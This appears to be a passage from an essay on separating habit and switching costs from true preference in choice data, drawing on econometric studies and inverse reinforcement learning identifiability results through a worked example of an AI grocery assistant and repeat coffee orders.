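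Such estimates can depend on how the model treats lasting tastes. Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, studied a subsidised insurance exchange. They gave each person a fixed effect for each plan and inferred inertia from how people switched when the plans changed. They found much smaller switching costs than standard logit or random-effects models did. Their result comes from a different market, so it does not contradict Handel's, but it is a reason for caution about the size of his estimate.

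### Events that override a choice

*Exploiting the Choice-Consumption Mismatch* (Sudhir and Yang, 2014) separates state dependence from taste using free car rental upgrades, in which customers get a larger car than the one they chose.

A random substitution would distinguish the two populations in the coffee example. Suppose the grocer runs short of option 0 and sends option 1 to a random selection of the customers who ordered option 0. In both populations, 18 percent of the customers who received what they ordered will choose option 1 the next week. Among those who received the substitute, the share is still 18 percent in population 1, because their tastes are the same as those of the customers who received option 0. In population 2, it is 82 percent if receiving a coffee has the same effect as choosing it.

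If inertia came from ordering rather than drinking, for example because the website saves the last order, the substitute would have no effect in population 2 either. A mismatch therefore reveals only inertia that comes from consumption.

Sudhir and Yang found true state dependence in repeat car rentals, and showed that estimates that ignore upgrades may overstate it. Their method works best if upgrades depend on which cars are available. If a company upgrades customers it expects to choose larger cars later, the upgrades no longer resemble random assignment.

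A strike can override choices on a much larger scale. In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before and after the strike. The chance of making the usual journey afterwards fell by 5.7 percentage points more among commuters who had departed from it during the strike than among those who had not.

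Commuters were not randomly assigned to the groups in this comparison. Someone about to change jobs, for example, might have travelled differently both during the strike and after it. Station closures did not depend on such plans, and Larcom and colleagues found a difference of only 0.9 points between commuters whose usual station had closed and everyone else. They consider this estimate too low because closures at interchange stations also disrupted many journeys in the comparison group. The true effect probably lies between the two figures.

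Larcom and colleagues attribute the change to information. Two days is a short time to form a new habit, and many commuters tried several routes after the strike before settling on one. The effect also tended to be larger where the Underground map, which is not drawn to scale, distorted distances more. Larcom and colleagues doubt that people had stuck to their old routes because trying others was too much trouble. By their calculation, that explanation would require the cost of testing one new route for a day to exceed £380.

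These commuters showed true state dependence in Heckman's sense, since trying a better route earlier would have changed how they travelled. But they had repeated a worse journey because they did not know about the better one. An IRL method trained on their journeys before the strike would have mistaken that ignorance for a preference.

Larcom and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the affected commuters did not discover a better route. Some may have returned to their old journey because it suited them, and others because two days away were not enough to break a habit. We can't tell these explanations apart using the strike.

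### Does a second environment reveal taste?

Even a perfect experiment on last week's choice would not fully reveal a customer's taste. The three kinds of customer in the earlier table of predictions (α = −1, γ = 2 and a discount factor δ of 0.9) have different tastes but make the same choices, so the experiment would change each one's choice probability by the same 46 points, from 27 to 73 percent.

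IRL researchers have their own remedy for this kind of ambiguity, which is to observe the same reward in two environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved when this works for people who follow the softmax rule. The environments may differ in the discount factor or in how actions change the state. Let E₁ and E₂ be averages over the next state s′ in each environment, given the current state s and action a. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if the equation

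w₁(s) − δ₁ × E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − δ₂ × E₂[w₂(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. Each side is a shaping term of the kind that changes a reward without changing behaviour. The condition therefore means that no such change, other than adding a constant, goes unnoticed in both environments. When it holds, the two sets of behaviour determine the reward up to a constant. If no reward fits both, the assumption that the person's reward stayed the same is wrong.

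A learner that only needs to predict behaviour in a third environment can do so even if the first two leave several possible rewards, as long as those rewards all imply the same behaviour in the third.

Now suppose two towns have different patterns of promotions, but in both, this week's choice becomes next week's state. The condition then fails for customers with the same discount factor. For any function h that depends only on the last choice, the shaping term δ × h(a) − h(s) does not involve promotions, so adding it to the reward changes no choices in either town. The grocer can use records from these towns to predict choices under a new pattern of promotions, but still cannot tell the three kinds of customer apart.

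In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) proved a general version of this for firms that compete over time. When the last action is always part of the next state, some ambiguity about the payoffs remains, no matter what else changes between two environments. In one calculation based on airlines, at most 225 independent combinations of 240 unknown payoffs could be determined. Liu and Lin cite Rolland and colleagues (2022) among the researchers who have given conditions under which several environments remove the ambiguity.

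A second environment does help if it changes what happens to the last choice. In the earlier example of a coffee machine that resets to option 0 every week, a customer's choice no longer affects next week's state, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both actions. The left-hand side must then be the same too, which requires w₁(0) = w₁(1), so the pair is value-distinguishing.

The table shows how often each kind of customer chooses option 1 when the machine is set to option 0.

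| | Entry cost 0, exit cost 2 | Entry cost 1, exit cost 1 | Entry cost 2, exit cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste per week | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary machine | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Ordinary machine, but she knows she will get option 0 next week | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Machine resets every week | 48% | 27% | 13% |
| Machine resets at random in 5% of weeks | 28% | 27% | 25% |

In the third row, the grocer has announced that it will override next week's order. The announcement changes the customer's behaviour but does not separate the three kinds of customer, because this week's choice still determines the cost of next week's delivery.

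The fourth row separates them. Suppose the grocer observes 48 percent, which is a log-odds of −0.1. With this machine, the log-odds equal her taste minus the entry cost. With the ordinary machine, the log-odds were −1, so the continuation term was −0.9, and dividing by δ gives V(1) − V(0) = −1. For a customer with α = −1 and γ = 2, the formula from the discussion of planning gives this difference as 1 minus the exit cost, so the exit cost is 2. Since the two costs sum to γ, the entry cost is 0 and her taste is −0.1.

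The calculation assumes she knows that the new machine resets. If she doesn't, she will still choose option 1 with probability 27 percent, and the grocer will infer a taste of 0 whichever kind of customer she is.

The last row shows why the environments should differ by a lot. If the grocer already knew how customers behave with the ordinary machine, it would need about two dozen choices with a machine that resets every week to tell the first kind from the second at the 95 percent level, but about 3,500 with one that resets in 5 percent of weeks. Liu and Lin found a similar problem in data on American Airlines and Southwest. The confidence interval for the best-measured effect of a rival on American's payoff was about six times as wide as the range of behaviour in the data.

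A known end date can replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour over a fixed number of periods can determine a constant reward, if the analyst knows what each final state is worth. In the coffee example, the last two weeks are enough to determine the reward. If a customer is about to move abroad and leave her machine behind, its setting is worth nothing to her afterwards, so in her final week she behaves as in the fourth row.

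These remedies suit switching costs that lie outside the person, such as a machine setting or a saved basket, but they are much harder to apply to psychological habits. The grocer can't make a customer forget what she drank last week, and if she moves abroad, she keeps the habit. Two customers with the same reward but different discount factors would also satisfy the condition, even with a habit. But the grocer would have to know both discount factors and have reason to believe that the customers had the same tastes and switching costs.

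### An assistant that experiments

An assistant that fills people's baskets could run experiments on one customer at a time. This would be especially useful for the woman who has ordered the same coffee every week for a year, since her record doesn't show what she orders after making a different choice.

Suppose the assistant sends her option 0 in ten separate weeks, and each time she goes back to option 1 the following week. If her choice depends only on her last coffee, the probability that she chooses option 1 after option 0 is at least 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. She also nearly always chooses option 1 again after having it. So, if neither switching cost is negative, she prefers option 1 to option 0, even if the assistant can't tell by how much.

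Habit takes longer to measure in customers who switch more often. Suppose a customer's chance of choosing coffee is 27 or 73 percent, depending on what she had last week, and the assistant picks every other order at random for a year. It would estimate the effect of last week's coffee at 46 points, give or take 34, and she would have chosen only half of her orders that year.

Habits that fade slowly require longer interventions. In the earlier habit-stock model, each purchase of option 1 adds 1 to the stock, and half of the stock fades every week. After a year of option 1, a customer's stock is close to 2. One week of option 0 reduces the stock only to 1, so if she then returns to option 1, the assistant may mistake the remaining habit for taste. Four weeks would reduce it to about 0.13, but she would receive a month of coffee she did not order and may become used to option 0 during that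 time.

The experiment can therefore change the habit it is meant to measure. Dubé and colleagues point out that if state dependence is real, firms can use discounts and promotions to make customers loyal to a product. A shop's assistant could do the same by changing defaults, and the shop may earn more from some of these habits than others.

The effect lasts longest for the most habitual customers. Suppose a customer likes both coffees equally but, like the customer described earlier, switches only about once every 400 weeks. If the assistant sends her option 0 for one week, she will keep ordering it for nearly eight years on average. Unless the assistant records its own interventions, it will later find hundreds of orders for option 0 and no sign that it caused the first one.

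## Should inertia count as part of what a person prefers?

One unrequested delivery may change what a customer orders for years. Whether the delivery harmed her depends on why she keeps reordering. We could not determine the reason even from a perfect estimate of the inertia parameter γ, because very different causes can make her equally likely to repeat her last choice.

- Switching may have a real cost, such as the capsules she would waste.
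- She may have acquired a taste. After a year of drinking this coffee, she enjoys it more than she did at first.
- She may not be paying attention. The website fills in last week's order, and she confirms it without looking.
- She may have a bias that she would disown. Changing feels risky to her, but on reflection she thinks the feeling is unfounded.

An assistant that serves a shopper's preferences should respect real costs and acquired tastes, and help her overcome a bias. Inattention is harder to classify, because ignoring small differences between coffees may be a sensible way to save time. Tests by Dubé and colleagues suggested that neither search nor learning was the main cause of brand inertia. They note that the remaining inertia can be described equivalently as shoppers behaving as if they enjoyed repeating a purchase, or as if switching had a psychological cost.

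### The same choices without a reward for repeating

The IRL reward used so far, u × a + γ × s × a, treats inertia as something the customer values. Rawat and Rust explain that economists estimate rewards partly to judge how policies affect people's welfare. If γ is in the reward, a welfare calculation counts all of it.

γ may instead belong to the process that turns her tastes into choices. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people who choose between ready-made routines as well as single actions. Someone who needs to cross a city may take a taxi because taxis have served her well, without considering a friend's bicycle, so an IRL method should not infer from her choice that she enjoys taxi rides.

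The grocer's website could produce the same effect. Suppose a customer can click on option 0, option 1 or "same as last week". She ignores the future, cares only about which coffee arrives, and picks one of the three buttons by the softmax rule. After a week on option 1, two of the buttons deliver option 1, so its odds are 2 × exp(u). After a week on option 0, two buttons deliver option 0, so the odds of option 1 are exp(u) / 2. Her log-odds are then u + 0.69 or u − 0.69, and γ is 1.39 regardless of her taste.

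Another customer has no such button but loses 0.69 each time she switches. Her choice probabilities are the same as the first customer's, and a discount changes both customers' log-odds by the same amount. The fixed-effects method would correctly estimate γ at 1.39 for both, but only the second is worse off when she switches.

The ambiguity remains even when customers plan ahead. A customer whose reward includes γ behaves the same as one whose reward is only u × a but who mistakenly adds γ whenever she plans. This is true in every environment, including one with a coffee machine that resets each week. So although observing a second environment can separate entry costs from exit costs, it can't show whether a customer actually bears a cost or mistakenly believes she does.

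Some decision processes can be distinguished by the choices they produce. Suppose a customer chooses option 1 in 27 percent of weeks after option 0 and 73 percent of weeks after option 1. She might have a γ of 2, or she might repeat her order without looking in 46 percent of weeks and choose at even odds in the others. A very large discount on option 0, worth 5 in log-odds, would show which. After a week on option 1, she would choose it again 2 percent of the time in the first case and 47 percent in the second.

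Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, cite two studies that separated inattention from switching costs, a problem researchers have often studied in health insurance. Allowing for inattention reduced the estimated switching costs from thousands of dollars to hundreds. Someone who wants to help inattentive people still has to judge whether paying attention would itself make them worse off.

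### When is a better plan worth the switch?

Suppose the customer could move to a coffee subscription that is better for her by 0.1 a week, in the same log-odds units as γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the improvement is worth

0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

Suppose γ is 2 and applies entirely to leaving her present subscription, although choices can't show how γ divides between entry and exit costs. If we ignore chance influences, she stays, because the benefit of switching before γ is counted is 1, which is less than 2. Switching would make her worse off by 1 if γ is a real one-off cost, but better off by 1 if it is a bias.

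Goldin and Reck represent the cases in between with a number π, the share of the apparent cost that reduces a person's welfare. In this example the net gain from switching is 1 − 2π, so she should switch if π is below one half.

| Why she acts as if switching cost 2 | π | Net gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| Switching really costs her 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Present bias: she gives the future 70% of the weight it deserves | 0.7 | −0.4 |
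| She thinks switching takes four times the effort it does | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Status quo bias | 0 | 1 |

People may reasonably disagree about which row applies. For example, economists still dispute whether people's reluctance to give up something they already have should count towards their welfare.

How much the answer matters depends on the econometric estimate of γ. If γ were 0.14, the fixed-effects estimate for cola, the customer should switch even if the whole cost were real. If γ were 3.03, as in population 2, she should switch only if π is below 0.33.

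According to Goldin and Reck, standard methods can recover γ from choices but not π, and a convincing test of π is hard to imagine. Using data on pension contributions at one American firm, they show that the best policy depends on π. If π was below 8 percent, or about $160 for the median employee, the best policy was to make everyone choose a contribution rate. Above that threshold, it was to set the default that the fewest employees would leave. They also prove that, more generally, forcing people to choose is the best policy when π is low enough for everyone, and the worst when it is close enough to 1.

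Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov had earlier found that the best default hardly depended on the explanation for inertia. Goldin and Reck argue that this tends to hold only when policymakers can't make people choose for themselves. Bernheim (2020) later found that weighted versions of the rule "minimise departures from the default" are approximately optimal in certain limiting cases, provided the designer and the choosers agree about the value of the activity.

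Health insurance raises the same problem. *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of a plan that has become worse than an alternative in every respect, although some people stay in it. If their switching costs are entirely real, abolishing the plan can only hurt them, since they would already have left if leaving were worthwhile. If the costs are mostly a bias, abolishing the plan helps them with little or no harm. The inertia that Handel measured among employees fits both explanations.

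### Habit as a rational choice

In their 1988 theory of rational addiction, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy defended the view that habits are preferences. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock that fades over time. A larger stock makes further consumption more attractive, and it may also raise or lower well-being directly. People foresee these effects and choose the consumption path that is best for them over their lifetime, so on this view even a smoker's habit is part of what she prefers.

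Acquired tastes fit the theory well. In the earlier habit-stock model, a customer's stock is about 2 after a year on one coffee. Suppose she has a separate stock for each coffee, and each unit adds 1 to her weekly enjoyment of it. If she moves to the subscription that is better by 0.1 a week, she loses 2 in the first week. The loss then halves each week as she acquires a taste for the new coffee. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses total 3.6 and the gain is only 1, so she should stay. With a discount factor of 0.99, the losses total 4.0 but the gain is 10, so she should switch.

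Her attachment is real in both cases, but she would have been better off starting with the other coffee. A sensible assistant with the lower discount factor would let her keep ordering her usual coffee and recommend the other one to new customers. An assistant that learned only from existing customers' orders would recommend the worse coffee to new customers.

Habits can also do harm that choices don't reveal. Suppose a week of drinking option 1 makes the customer sleep badly the next week, whichever coffee she then drinks. If she ignores the future, the harm doesn't affect her choices. If she plans ahead, it lowers her fixed effect α, and an analyst would mistake the harm for a weaker taste for option 1.

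The theory's best-known prediction is that people who foresee the effects of a habit will cut down before an announced price rise. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported in 1994 that American cigarette consumption responded to future prices in this way. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers with present bias, who smoke more than they themselves think best, would respond similarly. Evidence that people plan ahead therefore does not show that they endorse their habits. The difference matters for cigarette taxes, because only the present-bias model gives a reason to tax smokers for their own good.

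### Respecting choices when they conflict

Some economists try to judge welfare without deciding what caused each choice. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) separates the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare. A default is a typical example. The paper ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

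If last week's order is an ancillary condition, this rule ranks the subscriptions only when the customer would choose the same one from either starting point. In the worked example, she keeps whichever subscription she already has, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some options will go unranked. They prove that no rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

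An analyst can fill some gaps by disregarding certain choices, but has to justify doing so. Suppose the customer plans in the morning to order decaf, then takes her usual coffee at the checkout. One analyst might trust the morning plan because temptation was far away, while another might trust the later choice because only then could she fully appreciate the coffee. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her choices alone can't settle which analyst is right.

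One suggested test for an ancillary condition is to ask what would change if someone else made the choice. A car's colour means the same to its owner whoever picks it. The time at which she chooses is ancillary because it describes her act of choosing and would not carry over to a choice someone else made for her.

This test is useful for an automated assistant. If γ comes from a customer being used to the taste of one coffee, it remains whoever places the order. But if γ comes from the effort of comparing subscriptions and filling in forms, most of it disappears when the assistant does the work. In the worked example, she would then gain 1 from switching, even though she was right not to switch when she had to make the effort herself. An assistant that copied her past choices would not make the switch, even though her preferences favor it.

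With enough people, analysts can learn something about preferences even if each person chooses only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give a hypothetical example in which 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in to allow it, and 65 percent do when they must opt out to refuse. If the company assigns the defaults at random and no one chooses an option only when it isn't the default, then 40 percent would allow the use under either default, 35 percent would refuse under either, and 25 percent would follow the default.

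If consistent customers choose according to their preferences, 40 of every 75 of them, or 53 percent, prefer to share. Among all customers, between 40 and 65 percent prefer to share, depending on what the quarter who choose inconsistently want.

The same calculation gives little information for the grocer's delivery experiment in population 2. There, 64 percent of customers would choose whichever coffee they were randomly given, so the share who prefer option 1 could be anywhere from 18 to 82 percent. Assuming that these customers have similar preferences to those who would choose the same coffee either way would narrow the range, but the assumption may be wrong. In pension data, for example, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol.

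They suggest looking for something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily a default sways people but not what they want. Comparing the choices of people with more and less time would reveal the preferences of those whose susceptibility to the default changes. The grocer could vary how long customers have to confirm a basket, although this would not help with habits that persist however long people think.

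### Why simplicity does not separate bias from preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm can't learn people's biases and preferences together from behaviour alone, without any of these judgements. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the process, including any biases, that turns rewards into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

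They call the simplest such combinations degenerate. The table applies three of them to a customer who always repeats her last order.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Repeats the last order, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for repeating, 0 for switching |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for repeating, 0 for switching |

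In the first row, all of her inertia is habit, and in the second, all of it is preference. In the third, she hates repeating her order and always chooses the option she hates most.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward in any correct pair produces the person's behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs, so in any reasonable programming language the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so choosing the simplest pair can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

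To show that a preference for simplicity would actively mislead, they also need to show that the sensible explanation is more complex. They conjecture that it is, mainly because real biases are full of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a correct planner would have to reproduce such differences.

The theorem allows much stranger planners than econometric models do. Assuming softmax choice already rules out a customer who seeks the worst outcome. If an analyst also assumes that inertia adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, much of the remaining uncertainty is about π, which measures how γ divides between reward and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why more choice data will not determine π, but a plausible range for π may be enough to decide a particular case.

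### Modelling people's biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specified possible biases in advance. They modelled people who may have false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred beliefs, biases and preferences together. In one test, a simulated person walked through a small town three times, ending up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, she took a detour that avoided the doughnut shop.

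A standard model infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, because the detour suggested that she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54 percent thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but the comparison can't show that either is right, and the people were almost evenly divided.

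The detour is informative because a simple liking for doughnuts would not explain it. Ordinary inertia provides no such evidence. If the same choices are equally likely for every value of π, and the analyst's initial beliefs about π are independent of everything else, Bayesian inference will leave those beliefs unchanged. The grocer would learn more from a customer who turned off automatic reordering or asked the website to hide her last basket, since these actions suggest that she does not want her past orders to guide her.

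The grocer could also ask the customer. If she says she would be glad to have someone change her coffee, that is useful evidence that π is low. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's views of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. The analyst therefore still has to decide which statements to trust.

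Another approach is to learn the bias from tasks where the analyst already knows what people want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, prone to temptation, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the simulated people also made random errors. A neural network used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how they planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.

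The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred rewards. "Tempted" people don't foresee that a nearby reward will distract them from a better one.

| Method | Optimal | Tempted | Tempted, with errors | Average of all 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes people are optimal | 87% | 86% | 53% | 67% |
| Network assumes softmax choice | 74% | 74% | 77% | 80% |
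| Network learns from known rewards | 87% | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| Exact planning, no bias assumed | 98% | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the bias helped on average, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit, because exact planning did better for people who acted optimally. Exact planning also did better for most of the biased people who made no random errors, but it failed badly for several types of biased people who did.

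They also tested a version without known rewards. It obtained 86 percent on average when the network was initialized with the assumption that people plan well, and 3 percent when it was not. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest, the method needed some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their goals.

Cundy and Filan tested their model of routines on real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links between Wikipedia articles to reach a target page. Allowing for routines made the model much better at predicting players' targets. This is stronger evidence than agreement with human judges, because the game records the true target. However, the experiment tested how well the model infers goals, not whether players would endorse their routines.

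Later research examines when such models help or mislead. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a bias makes preferences easier to infer. A rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, whereas an optimist risks it to reach the reward she prefers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions for how far a person can depart from the standard models before an IRL method infers her reward incorrectly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on research that attributes biases to limited mental resources. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumed their behaviour followed a fixed rule, which poorly describes someone whose habits are still forming.

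A grocer could adapt Shah and colleagues' approach by measuring inertia in a game. Suppose customers earn points for choosing between two boxes, and repeating a choice has no advantage. If a customer's γ is 1.5 in the game and 2 when she shops, and the same bias operates in both, then only 0.5 of her shopping inertia reflects a real switching cost or an acquired taste. The assistant should recommend the better subscription, because she would gain 1 from it and lose only 0.5 by switching.

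The result depends on the bias carrying over from the game to the shop. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks. The grocer must also be right that repeating a choice in the game has no value to her. If she repeats her choices there to save mental effort, some of the 1.5 is a real cost, which the game has not separated from bias.
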